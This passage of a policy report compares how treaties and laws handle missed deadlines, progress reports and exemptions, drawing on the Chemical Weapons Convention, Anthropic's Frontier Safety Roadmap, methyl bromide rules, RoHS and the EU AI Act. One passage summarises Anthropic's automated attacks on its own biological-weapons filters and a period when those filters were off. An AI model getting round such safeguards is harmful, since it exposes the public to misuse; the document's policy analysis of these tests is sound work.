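- Each late state would finish "in the shortest time possible" and submit a plan with its own completion date.
- It would report and answer for its progress at every regular Council session, and to all the members once a year.
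- The OPCW's Director-General would report separately, using the inspectors' information.
- Council delegations would visit Russia and the United States in alternate years, and Libya every two years, to see plants and meet officials.

The members imposed no sanctions and accepted that the delay was unrelated to the three states' commitment to the treaty. Iran objected, wanting the decision to recognise non-compliance, refer it to the United Nations and set a strict time limit. Arms Control Today's *OPCW Prepares for More Libya Inspections* reported that every other member had agreed to the draft after two years of discussion.

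Russia finished destroying its last 40% in September 2017, more than five years late, and the United States finished its last 10% in July 2023, more than eleven years late. Most of the remaining American weapons were at two sites, in Colorado and Kentucky, where the destruction plants were not yet operating in 2012. Someone who knew only these percentages would have expected the United States to finish first. Progress reports therefore need a second figure alongside the percentage, such as how many of the remaining weapons are at a site with a working plant.

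Once the limit had failed, the reporting clearly did not force a quick finish, and nobody can show that either country would have gone slower without it. Both governments had already spent heavily on destruction and wanted to be rid of dangerous old weapons. But each year the other members could see from the reports of inspectors who did not work for the late state that the stockpiles were shrinking. They could therefore tell a government that was late from one that had decided to keep its weapons, which probably made it easier to stay patient without abandoning the treaty. Iran's objection still has force, since a late state could choose its own new date and faced no stated consequence for missing that one too.

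The same procedure would be less useful to an AI regulator. Inspectors can keep a running total of destroyed shells because a destroyed shell stays destroyed, but a security control that works in March may fail in April after a software update. The regulator therefore needs to retest controls as well as count them.

### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

The closest counterpart among frontier developers is Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals introduced in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary safety framework that requires the Roadmap, calls these goals "not hard commitments but rather public goals" that the company will grade openly. GovAI, a research organisation, also calls them non-binding in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic may change a goal, but has pledged to try not to weaken one just because it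 cannot meet it. Even after Illinois starts holding large developers to their frameworks in 2028, a missed goal might not be a breach, because the policy requires Anthropic to keep a roadmap and report on it, not to reach every target.

Anthropic (2026) lists the current goals and logs each change, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the old wording. Together they show what had happened to the eight original goals by 19 October 2026.

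| Goal | Original target | Outcome by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met; one follow-up step moved from 15 May to 30 September |
| Review how long to keep customer data | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March |
| Publish policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | Counted as met on 8 July |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Reworded in July, retired in October |
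| Find weaknesses in its safeguards better than paid outsiders do | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |
| Automate investigations of misuse | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Monitor all critical internal AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Upgrade security across the company | 1 July 2027 | Open; two areas added in October |

In October Anthropic also added two policy proposals, due in December 2026 and January 2027.

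The fifth goal had the best milestone. Anthropic had promised to compare its own method for defeating its biological-weapons filters with the attacks outsiders found in its *bug bounty*, a programme that pays people who find flaws. It tested both on eight questions and three generations of filters. The automated method beat the best human attack in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other, taking one or two days each instead of weeks or months. Anthropic judged the results itself and had not yet published the details, but it had set the test in February and could have failed it.

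The goal on Claude's Constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, went less well. Anthropic kept the document current and reported assessments of its models against it. But it stopped routinely running one promised check of training data, because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and it tested its own alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended. By that account Anthropic partly missed the goal, but the archive lists it as "Retired".

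In the follow-up step on security, Anthropic was to list the components of a highly isolated research environment and analyse the costs and timelines. Ten days before the deadline, it announced a delay of four and a half months so that staff could do more urgent security work. The reason was respectable, and Anthropic gave it in time. In October it reported the list and a working prototype, and wrote that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal. It did not state whether the analysis of costs and timelines was complete, which a regulator would ask because the original goal included that analysis.

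The policy also requires Anthropic to publish a *Risk Report* every three to six months, discussing changes to the Roadmap and any goals it failed to meet. Anthropic published one on 14 August 2026, so the next is due by mid-February 2027. That report's description of the retired goal will be a fair test of whether Anthropic grades itself openly.

The AI commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that public goals are not commitments. He is right, but a regulator can make the log and the archive mandatory. Without the log and the archive, outsiders would have had to save copies of the page to notice most of these changes.

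### Interim reports under the European code of practice

Sometimes the report itself is late. Developers that have signed the European code of practice for general-purpose AI are asked to give the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, a Safety and Security Model Report before they put a model on the market. According to the law firm BCLP, the report must explain how the developer identified, analysed and reduced *systemic risks*, the large-scale dangers that the most capable models may pose. The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) allows a short delay of the full report if the developer files an interim one.

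This small conditional extension is sensible if the developer only has writing left to do, but much less so if testing is unfinished, because people are already using the model while the AI Office waits. An interim report should therefore include the developer's conclusion about each serious risk, the tests behind it, the safeguards already running and a list of anything unfinished. Detailed methods and background can wait for the full report. If the full report reaches a different conclusion, the developer should have to explain the change on the first page.

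The code sets separate, shorter deadlines for reporting incidents. According to BCLP, the deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. For a missed milestone, a drafter can similarly require a brief notice within days, before the next regular report.

### How often, to whom, and with what result

A problem can stay hidden for up to roughly the interval between reports, plus the time allowed for filing and the time the regulator takes to read the report. An annual report under the Chemical Weapons Convention was due 60 days after the year ended, so a problem in the first week could have gone unreported for fourteen months. The 90-day reports cut that to about three months. Anthropic's Risk Reports can lag by up to seven months because each may describe the situation as it stood 30 days before publication.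 But its Roadmap log recorded the outcome of each goal due in 2026 within three weeks of the target date.

Suppose a developer with a six-month extension must report every two months. If it files each report within a week of the period's end and the regulator reads it within two weeks, a problem could stay hidden from the regulator for almost twelve weeks, nearly half the extension. Requiring the developer to announce a missed milestone within five working days cuts this to about three weeks, including the regulator's reading time. The last milestone should also leave time for repairs. If repairs take eight weeks, it should fall at least eleven weeks before the extension ends.

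**The regulator should receive the evidence, and the results should be public.** A published list of unfinished security controls would help thieves, which is one reason Anthropic gives for redacting its Roadmap. But each milestone's date, whether the developer met it, and any new date can nearly always be public, as they largely were for American railroads. The developer should mark each omission, and someone who has seen the full text should confirm that the public version is not misleading.

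Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a model that could double the pace of AI progress and omits so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions. Anthropic's oversight trust can also ask for a review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and must be free to publish criticism. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February Risk Report and published two versions of its review, one on the text it originally received and another on the changes it expected. It also listed the differences so readers could see what had changed since the first draft.

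When a report shows a missed milestone, the regulator should act, even if that milestone is not one of the dated steps that end the extension automatically. A first miss should lead to a visit from the regulator and a recovery plan within two weeks, and a second to a formal review of the extension. A late report should also count as a missed milestone, because otherwise a developer in trouble will file nothing.

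Harsh treatment of bad news encourages lying, however. Let *m* be what it costs a developer to admit a missed milestone, *F* the penalty for a false report, and *q* the chance that the regulator discovers the lie. Admitting the miss is cheaper when

q × F > m.

If the regulator catches one false report in four, the penalty for lying must be more than four times the loss from admitting a miss. Surprise tests help by raising the chance of catching a false report, and a mild response to a first miss helps by reducing the loss from admitting it.

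### How reports go wrong

**Some reports count effort instead of results.** The eleven new engineers in the bad entry are an example. Anthropic's first goal for its security projects had the same problem because it only required the company to choose and begin them, though Anthropic soon replaced it with goals that required a product. A regulator can check for this by asking whether the developer could meet the milestone while the danger stayed the same. If so, the milestone may still be useful early on, but it needs a later one that measures the result.

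**Companies can also change milestones after missing them.** In a 2024 review of its own compliance, still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a round of model evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It then lengthened the interval to six months. Its reason, that rushing makes the tests worse, is plausible, and the three-day delay did little harm. But a regulator would have wanted to know why missing the deadline by three days justified adding three months to the interval.

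Smaller changes of wording deserve the same attention. In July 2026, Anthropic "clarified" that it would update the public Constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version. It had previously promised to do so within 90 days of the internal update, so the 90 days now start later. To catch such changes, the regulator should keep the first version of every milestone, judge the developer against it, and show the revised version beside it. A developer may have good reasons to change a goal, but it should have to give them before the deadline.

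**The reliability of self-reported data depends on what the developer knows and how candid it is.** The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the company's August 2026 Risk Report, which disclosed that the filters had been off for those exchanges for eleven months. Anthropic also lowered the safety verdict it had given itself in February. The disclosure supports self-reporting, because outsiders might never have found the gap. But it also shows how long an internal failure can last at a company that publishes regular reports.

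A regulator can check a progress report against evidence that the developer did not prepare for it, such as a cloud provider's access logs, a supplier's delivery dates or the results of a surprise test. Employees can also check the developer's claims. Anthropic gives all its full-time staff the unredacted Roadmap, and in March 2026 it published a policy that gives them more ways to report possible violations. A law can protect employees who tell the regulator that a report is false.

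**Finally, the report may go unread.** Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the August report so informative that he dropped his earlier scepticism, but he also noted that it was 186 pages long. Few people will read that much several times a year. In a smaller example, Anthropic's Roadmap gave the wrong date for its follow-up security step in May 2026, 15 September instead of 30 September, and Anthropic did not correct it until 29 July. Perhaps readers noticed and thought it trivial, but a regulator tracking that milestone would have asked about it within a week.

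A drafter can require each report to open with a one-page table, and require the regulator to reply in writing within two weeks, stating which milestones it accepts as met and how it checked them. The legislature can then tell from missing replies whether the regulator has stopped reading the reports. The Chemical Weapons Convention's members went further and made people answer questions in person. The American delegation's *Address to the Sixteenth Conference of the States Parties* mentions that the Pentagon official in charge of the delayed programme came to brief them two years in a row. A developer's head of security could brief a regulator in the same way, and preparing for the briefing would probably lead them to read the report.

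## Granting exemptions and treating systems already on the market

A developer with an extension must eventually comply and report its progress until it does. Other developers may never have to comply, because the law excludes their type of system, exempts them by name, sets lighter requirements for small firms, or does not cover systems already on the market. People often call all four arrangements exemptions, but they have different justifications and fail in different ways.

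| Device | What justifies it | How it should end | How it spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class exemption | The duty does not fit the class, or another law covers the same risk | On a set date, unless someone proves it is still needed | People relabel other uses so that they fall into the class |
| Individual waiver | Compliance is impossible, or would do harm, in one particular case | After a set period, with a new application each time | Competitors ask for the same treatment |
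| Lighter duty for small firms | Fixed compliance costs weigh more on a small firm | When the firm outgrows the threshold | Lawmakers raise the threshold, or firms split to stay below it |
| Legacy rule | Sellers and buyers relied on the old law | On a set date, or earlier if the product changes | Sellers release early and keep selling the old design |

In the audit example, a class exemption might cover every model used only for weather forecasting, and a legacy rule might cover every model released before 2028. Because developers don't have to apply for either, both are easy to administer, but both can also go unreviewed once they are in place.

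### Methyl bromide

Methyl bromide, a gas that kills pests in soil, buildings and cargo, damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, required developed countries to stop producing and consuming it from 2005, and developing countries from 2015. After those dates, a country could continue a use only if the other members agreed. Although called exemptions in the treaty, these permissions resemble waivers because each covers a named country, a use and a quantity for a limited period.

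In 1992 the members wrote a test for "essential" uses of ozone-damaging chemicals other than methyl bromide (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, *Decision IV/25*). In 1997 they wrote a separate test for "critical" uses of methyl bromide (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, *Decision IX/6*).

| Condition | Essential use | Critical use |
|---|---|---|
| Why the use matters | Health, safety or the functioning of society, including its culture | Losing the chemical would significantly disrupt a market |
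| Alternatives | None that is feasible and acceptable for health and the environment | The same, judged for the particular crop and circumstances |
| Limiting the damage | The user has taken all economically feasible steps to reduce use and emissions | The user has taken all technically and economically feasible steps |
| Existing stocks | Not sufficient | Not sufficient |
| Work on alternatives | The treaty's expert panel recommends steps | The country must show that it is making an appropriate effort |

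The first condition of the critical-use test is easier to meet, since a market can be badly disrupted without any threat to health or society. But drafters of AI standards should copy the test's last condition. A developed country had to show that it had research programmes to develop and introduce alternatives, so it could not keep its exemption just by pointing out that no alternative existed yet.

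A country nominated a use. A committee of the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) then checked it against the criteria and could recommend the full amount, recommend less, or say it could not assess the request and ask for more information. The member countries made the final decision. For 2008, they approved 6,990 of the 8,298 tonnes requested.

According to TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), requests for methyl bromide exemptions fell from 18,700 tonnes in more than 140 nominations for 2005 to less than 3 tonnes in a single nomination for 2025. The largest increase during that period, from 484 tonnes for 2014 to 917 for 2015, came when the ban began to apply to developing countries. The last request came from Canada, for a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island. The members approved 2.85 tonnes in the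 UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8*, which also records Canada's promise not to request an exemption for 2026. No country submitted a nomination in 2026.

The figures overstate the switch to alternatives a little, because some countries could use up old stocks instead of asking for new supplies. TEAP's committee thinks about 1,000 tonnes of unreported stocks may remain. Even so, the fall is very large, and the procedure probably contributed. Permission expired at the end of each period, and a country that applied again had to explain why the previous year's research had not solved the problem.

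In an emergency, the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/7* let a country use up to 20 tonnes of methyl bromide after only notifying the treaty's secretariat, and the panel later checked the use against the critical-use criteria. An AI law could include a similar exemption for a hospital or power grid that urgently needs a system without its paperwork. The limit would need regular review, because 20 tonnes was tiny compared with the requests for 2005 but seven times Canada's last exemption.

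### The exemption nobody had to renew

*Quarantine and pre-shipment* uses, which stop pests from crossing borders or prepare goods for export, have always bypassed this procedure under a class exemption with no end date and no yearly nomination. According to NAPPO, the North American plant protection organisation, exempt consumption has been about 10,000 tons a year for over 25 years, though use per shipment may have fallen because agricultural trade grew over that period. Countries reported about 8,000 tonnes in 2024, according to TEAP (2026). Only a few tonnes were still going through the critical-use procedure that year.

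There is good reason to keep part of this exemption, because a foreign beetle can destroy a forest. TEAP accepts that many countries may need the gas against specific quarantine pests for a long time. For pre-shipment treatment, however, it lists several alternatives that work at least as well, and suggests that members consider limiting the exemption to quarantine.

The quarantine exemption has also widened, because the United States counts soil treatment for nursery crops as a quarantine use. It is the only member that does. The others treated it as a controlled use and phased it out under the critical-use procedure. A Canadian strawberry nursery therefore needed the treaty members' approval for its 2.85 tonnes of methyl bromide, while American nurseries could treat their soil under an exemption that nobody reviews. TEAP reported up to 1,476 tonnes of such use in 2009. It believes the amount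 has since fallen but has no accurate figure.

Exempt uses can shrink because of pressures outside the exemption itself. New Zealand's exempt consumption of methyl bromide fell from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 tonnes in 2024, helped by equipment that recaptures the gas, treatment with another chemical, and stricter domestic limits on exposure. Part of the drop was use that moved abroad, because exporters arranged for some logs to be treated with methyl bromide on arrival in India.

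In an AI law, "research", "security testing" and "internal use" are the labels most likely to stretch in this way. The regulator can limit this by requiring developers to register each exempt use and by publishing the total every year, since a growing total would at least prompt questions.

### RoHS and the renewal that keeps an exemption alive

The European Union's directive on hazardous substances in electronics, known as RoHS, restricts ten substances, including lead and mercury. Its exemptions cover technical applications, such as lead in certain solders, and any manufacturer can use them. An applicant must show that substitution is impracticable, that the substitutes are unreliable, or that they would do more harm than good overall. Exemptions last at most five years for most equipment and seven for medical devices and measuring instruments.

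As in the critical-use procedure, the exemption expires and the applicant carries the burden of proof, but the renewal clause is less strict. A manufacturer must apply for renewal 18 months before the exemption expires, and the European Commission should normally decide at least six months before that date. If the Commission is late, the exemption remains valid until it decides.

| Exemption | Renewal requested | Original expiry | Commission's decision |
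|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury in common fluorescent lamps | January 2015 | July 2016 | December 2021 |
| Lead in metal alloys and some solders | January 2020 | July 2021 | September 2025 |

The lamp decision took almost seven years and the lead decision more than five and a half. The delay probably made little difference for lead, because the Commission mostly renewed the exemptions. It mattered more for lamps, because LED replacements had been on sale for years and the exemptions for the most common lamps did not end until 2023, about seven years after their original expiry date.

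The clause reasonably protects a manufacturer from being in breach of the law because the Commission is slow, since no manufacturer can redesign its products within a week of an official missing a deadline. But it also means that the Commission's delay always helps the applicant, so a firm that expects a refusal has an incentive to file a long request and answer questions slowly.

**A drafter should decide whether an exemption lapses or continues when the regulator does nothing.** Under the critical-use procedure it lapsed, which protected the ozone layer but could have hurt a farmer with a good case. Under RoHS it continues until the regulator decides, however long that takes. A compromise is to keep an exemption valid for up to six months past its expiry while a complete and timely request is pending. After that, it would lapse unless the regulator published a decision to prolong it. The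 automatic extension of American railroads' deadline was similarly limited to the 90 days the regulator had to decide.

### The AI Act's legacy rule

Article 111 of the AI Act decides what happens to systems that are already on the market when the rules for high-risk AI begin. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) rewrote part of it, and recital 39 of that regulation explains how to read the new text. The rule works in these steps:

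1. Find the date on which the high-risk rules begin for the system (2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for Annex I products).
2. Check whether at least one unit of the same type and model was lawfully on the Union market, or in service, before that date.
3. If so, the provider may go on selling further units without new duties or certification, as long as the design stays the same.
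4. If the provider significantly changes the design after that date, it must comply in full, which includes having the system's conformity assessed.
5. If the system is intended for public authorities, its provider and the authorities using it must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The Act's bans apply to both old and new systems. But if a company sells the first copy of a recruitment tool to one employer in November 2027, it may sell identical copies to other private employers in 2035 without taking on the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Those employers will have no duties as users of a high-risk system either.

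The one-unit reading in the second step appears in the recital, not the article. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that recitals are not binding on their own, although courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles. The reading suits a factory that makes identical X-ray machines, because wear, new parts and changing demand eventually lead it to stop making any one design. But software can be copied at almost no cost, so an old design can stay on sale for as long as customers want it.

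Article 111 treats other groups of older systems less generously:

| What was already on the market | Cut-off date | Must comply by |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems for private customers | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | No date, unless the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems for public authorities | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2030 |
| AI in the Union's large shared databases, such as those for visas and border control | 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |
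| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video, for the duty to mark their output | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The EU AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models already on the market two extra years to comply, and this deadline applies even if they never change the model. Developers of existing systems that generate content get four months before they must mark it as AI-generated. Only high-risk systems for private customers can stay exempt permanently, although the Act treats high-risk systems as more dangerous than most others.

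The amendment also widened the legacy rule by more than the postponement required. In the old text, shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up version, the rule covered only high-risk systems on the market before 2 August 2026, even though the requirements for Annex I products were to begin a year later. The new text ties the cut-off to the day the requirements begin. For AI in medical devices, this delayed the cut-off by two years, although the requirements themselves were delayed by only one.

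For systems used by public authorities, however, the change shortened the transition period, because the final date of August 2030 did not move. A provider of an Annex III system would have had four years between the cut-off and that date under the old text, and now has two years and eight months. A provider that sells the same tool to ministries and banks may decide to make both versions comply, since it has to do most of the work for the ministries anyway.

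### The incentive to release early

In April, before lawmakers settled the final text, Soares (2026) reported critics' objections in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the provision "a loophole". He warned that it encourages companies to release systems before the rules begin, especially riskier systems, which would face the most duties. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, gave the example of a hiring system that could remain outside the Act indefinitely if its provider launched it before December 2027. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, expected companies to rush their systems to market.

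Their reasoning is sound, but it is a prediction, because nobody could have measured such a race by October 2026, fourteen months before the first cut-off. The postponement does strengthen the incentive, because it gives companies more time to release new products that can stay exempt.

Two things weaken the incentive. A company that wants to keep its exemption must leave the design largely alone, a serious handicap when competitors improve their products every few months. Large customers may also insist on a system that meets the Act, because other laws on discrimination and data protection still apply to those customers. Companies are therefore most likely to use the exemption for cheap, stable tools with undemanding buyers, which may also be the tools that most need checking.

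Regulators have good reasons to exempt existing products from new requirements. A provider that obeyed the law when it designed a system could not have planned for requirements that did not yet exist. Its customers may have trained staff and connected the system to their own software, and switching off a working device in a hospital may harm patients. If every old system needed an assessment at once, the few assessment bodies would face a backlog like that of Europe's medical device certifiers. Most of these arguments weaken with time, so they support several years of relief for products already in use but not permanent relief for new copies sold in 2035.

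The reasons for exempting existing systems don't apply to products launched after the rules were known. The European Parliament and the Council agreed on the new dates on 7 May 2026. If they had exempted only systems on the market that day, no provider could have gained by rushing out a product afterwards, and providers of later systems would still have had at least eighteen months to prepare. Where an early cut-off isn't possible, drafters can make the exemption temporary. If compliance costs a provider €100,000 a year and it sells a tool for eight years, a permanent exemption saves it €800,000. A three-year exemption saves it only €300,000, which gives it much less reason to rush the launch.

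### When an update makes a new system

How long a legacy system stays exempt depends on what counts as a significant change in its design. The Act does not define that phrase, but it defines a *substantial modification* as a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's purpose. Recital 177 of the original Act treats the two as equivalent in substance.

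That definition fits legacy systems badly. A system that went on sale before the rules began may never have had a conformity assessment under the Act, so there may be no plan to compare the change with. The requirements also did not apply to it, so it is hard to decide whether a change affects its compliance. An authority can still ask whether the change would have affected compliance if the requirements had applied, but a provider could reasonably disagree with its answer.

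Some cases are fairly clear. Correcting a spelling mistake on a screen is not a significant change, and using a recruitment tool to choose whom to dismiss gives it a new purpose. The difficult cases lie between these:

- **The provider retrains the system on new data.** The code may be identical, but the system can rank applicants quite differently.
- **The provider replaces the language model inside it.** Many tools rely on another company's model, and that company may withdraw the old version. The provider of the tool then has to change it whether it wants to or not.
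- **The provider makes many small updates.** Suppose each monthly update alters a random 3% of the tool's decisions. No single update looks significant, but after a year about 31% of decisions will have been altered at least once.

If any change to an AI system ended its exemption, most exemptions would end quickly, since few AI products stay the same for a year. Providers would also be discouraged from fixing faults. A company that discovers its tool marks down older applicants might not correct it if doing so meant paying for a full assessment. Allowing more changes avoids that problem but lets a provider replace the whole system piece by piece while keeping the exemption.

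The drafter can reduce both risks by comparing each version with the original, not with the version before it:

> A high-risk system on the market on 7 May 2026 may remain on sale until 2 December 2030 without complying with this chapter. Its provider must register it and deposit a working copy with the regulator by 2 December 2027. The provider must comply in full before it gives the system a new purpose, replaces the underlying model, or releases a version whose decisions differ from the deposited copy's in more than 5% of the regulator's test cases. Changes that only repair a security flaw or reduce a harm reported to the regulator do not trigger this duty.

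The 5% figure is a judgement, and a tool that grades exams may need a different one from a tool that steers a crane. The regulator should keep the test cases secret, because a provider that knew them could preserve the system's answers to those cases while changing its other answers. Registration would also show how many exempt systems there are, which Article 111 does not require anyone to count.

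### Waivers in the US government

The US government has tried waivers for its own use of AI. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued memorandum M-24-10, which required federal agencies to apply minimum safeguards, such as testing and impact assessments, to AI that could affect people's safety or rights. An agency that had not done so for a system by 1 December 2024 had to stop using it unless the agency obtained one of two kinds of relief.

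OMB could extend the deadline for a particular use by up to a year if the agency explained why it could not comply, how it was limiting the risk in the meantime, and how it would finish the work. The agency's own chief AI officer could also waive a safeguard for a particular system if a written risk assessment showed that the safeguard would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer had to report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and confirm every year that it was still justified, and the agency had to publish a summary.

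The first ground is sensible. Telling a suspected fraudster how a detection system works, for instance, could defeat its purpose. The weakness is that the official who granted the waiver worked for the agency that wanted it. An extension needed OMB's approval and had an end date, while a waiver could continue for as long as the agency's officer kept confirming it.

In April 2025 OMB replaced the memorandum with M-25-21, which merged the two risk categories into one, "high-impact AI", and kept the waiver on much the same grounds. It gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place, sixteen months after the original deadline. It also exempted pilot projects of limited scale and duration, an exemption that could widen if agencies prolong their pilots.

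The government's combined inventory of December 2024 listed more than 1,700 uses of AI and classed 227 of them as affecting safety or rights. In September 2025 many agencies published plans for complying with M-25-21. The plans describe how officers will grant, track and withdraw waivers, but not which systems lack which safeguards. The yearly summaries of waivers are more useful for finding that out. An agency with no waivers should have to publish that fact, so that readers don't think its summary is missing.

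Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let private companies ask the White House science office to waive or modify federal rules that hinder an AI product. A company would have to describe the risks and how it planned to limit them. A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it four times, for a total of ten years. The Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, and Congress had not passed it by the end of 2025.

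Supporters can argue that some rules predate AI and block useful products for no good reason, and that a supervised trial would produce evidence for changing them. Two years is a reasonable length for a trial, but ten years is long enough for a company to build a business on the waiver. Its competitors would then have to seek the same relief or pay costs that the company avoids. Under the bill, an agency that fails to answer in time is also presumed to have no objection. A slow authority under RoHS prolongs an exemption that was already examined, whereas a slow agency under this bill could help to create a new one. A safer bill would treat silence as a refusal and require a report on the previous two years' results for each renewal.

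### Small firms and other product laws

The argument for giving small firms lighter duties is that the same compliance cost takes a larger share of their revenue. A risk-management system that costs €200,000 takes 10% of the revenue of a firm earning €2 million, but only 0.01% for a firm earning €2 billion. The AI Act therefore lets small and medium-sized firms submit simpler technical documents, among other concessions.

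The 2026 amendment extended several of these concessions to *small mid-caps*, firms that have outgrown the definition of a medium-sized company but have fewer than 750 employees. Lawmakers reasonably wanted to spare growing firms a sudden jump in duties, but these firms now face a new jump at the next threshold, where the same argument will apply again. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes that this extension was in the Commission's first proposal and changed little during the negotiations.

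Such relief can exclude some breaches, as the concession on fines does. For most breaches, the Act allows a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small mid-cap the lower figure now applies, so a firm with a turnover of €100 million risks at most €3 million instead of €15 million. The amendment did not extend this relief to breaches of the Act's bans.

A firm's size is a poor guide to the danger of its product. Ten people can sell a hiring tool that assesses a million applicants, and a small laboratory may train a model that is as useful to an attacker as a large company's. The better concessions to small firms reduce paperwork, lower fees or provide free help, without changing the safety requirement. If a law exempts small developers from a requirement entirely, as Illinois does for its audit duty, the requirement should still apply to any developer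 whose model has a specified dangerous capability, whatever its revenue.

Another kind of exemption leaves a product to a different law. The amendment took AI in machinery out of most of the AI Act and required the Commission to write matching requirements into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to Cuatrecasas, Parliament had wanted to treat all the listed product laws this way, but the final text did so only for machinery. Soares reports that Michael McNamara, Parliament's lead negotiator, had warned that relying on separate product laws could delay standards. Caroli worried that a talking doll could tell a child to do something harmful before anyone had updated the toy rules.

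The machinery exemption comes with a deadline for replacement rules, which partly addresses that concern. But if the Commission misses the deadline, AI in new machines will be subject to neither set of requirements. Lawmakers could have prevented this by making the exemption take effect only when the replacement rules do.

### Research and national security

The AI Act does not cover systems or models developed and used solely for scientific research, or the testing and development of a product before its release. Researchers often do not know what a system will do until they have built it, and they could not realistically complete a full assessment for every failed experiment. The exclusion does not apply to tests in real-world conditions, because these can affect people who never agreed to take part.

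A frontier model can pose risks long before its release, because staff may use it or a thief may copy it. A research exemption should therefore excuse frontier developers from duties that protect customers, such as providing instructions for use, but not from duties to secure the model, test it for dangerous capabilities and report incidents. The exemption should end when people start to rely on the model for ordinary work, even if the company still calls that work research.

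The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. National governments in the Union kept responsibility for their own security, and publishing how a defence system works could help an enemy. A system that also has a civilian use is still covered, which helps prevent a company from using one government contract to shield a model it also sells to banks. However, outsiders would find it hard to check an exemption based on national security.

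A law for frontier developers should keep that word and attach the exemption to the particular use, not to the model or the company. Classified systems still need inspection, which an auditor with security clearance could carry out and report to a committee of the legislature. The public could still learn how many systems were exempt and when they were last examined.

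## Enforcing the deadline when it is missed

A developer with no exemption or extension may still miss its deadline. If the law leaves the response entirely to an official, that official must choose between imposing a punishment that may look excessive and tolerating a breach that every other developer will notice. A default consequence takes effect automatically, which removes part of that choice, but somebody still has to carry it out.

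### Four possible consequences

| Consequence | Who must act | Would a regulator use it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off fine | An official opens a case and usually has to persuade a court | Yes, if the sum is bearable | A developer that has paid has no further reason to hurry |
| Daily penalty | An official establishes the breach and collects the money; the sum grows by itself | Probably, because the first days cost little | The developer may bargain down the total |
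| Bar on release | The developer holds the model back; the regulator acts only if it does not | Yes for new models, rarely for models already in use | It costs little if the developer has no launch planned |
| Bar on further training | The developer stops; inspectors need some way to see that it has | Rarely | Outsiders can hardly observe it, and interruption is expensive |

California, New York and Illinois rely on fines. In each state only the attorney general can sue for them, and New York's statute expressly gives private parties no right to sue. If the attorney general has more urgent cases or doesn't want a fight with a large employer, a late developer pays nothing. An attorney general who does sue runs little political risk, because a fine doesn't take a product away from customers.

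A daily penalty suits a missed deadline because the breach continues until the developer complies. Members of Congress have proposed several. The bill summarised in PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* would charge at least $100,000 for each day that a non-compliant model stays available. Another bill, introduced in September, would allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026). The draft described in Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* would allow up to $1 million a day.

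A ban on release can take effect without a decision by any official. Under the Senate bill described in Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, nobody could deploy an advanced system unless its developer complied with a federal testing programme. A developer that had not complied would have to withhold the model or knowingly break the law, and its cloud provider and business customers would have their own reasons to avoid an unlawful product. In Europe, a restriction takes effect only if the Commission decides to impose it. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict access to them since 2 August 2026.

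It is unclear whether the Commission would order a company to withdraw a model that thousands of businesses use. Henna Virkkunen, its head of technology policy, said in October that a company which calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, but that falls far short of ordering a withdrawal. The American court that reviewed the car emission deadline in 1973 did not believe that the regulator would ever shut down the car industry. A ban limited to new models is a much more credible threat, because customers would keep the models they already have.

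The effect of a ban on new releases depends on the developer's release schedule. A developer that launched a model the week before the deadline might lose nothing for months, while one planning a launch the week after would lose a great deal. A daily penalty applies regardless of the release schedule, so the two work better together.

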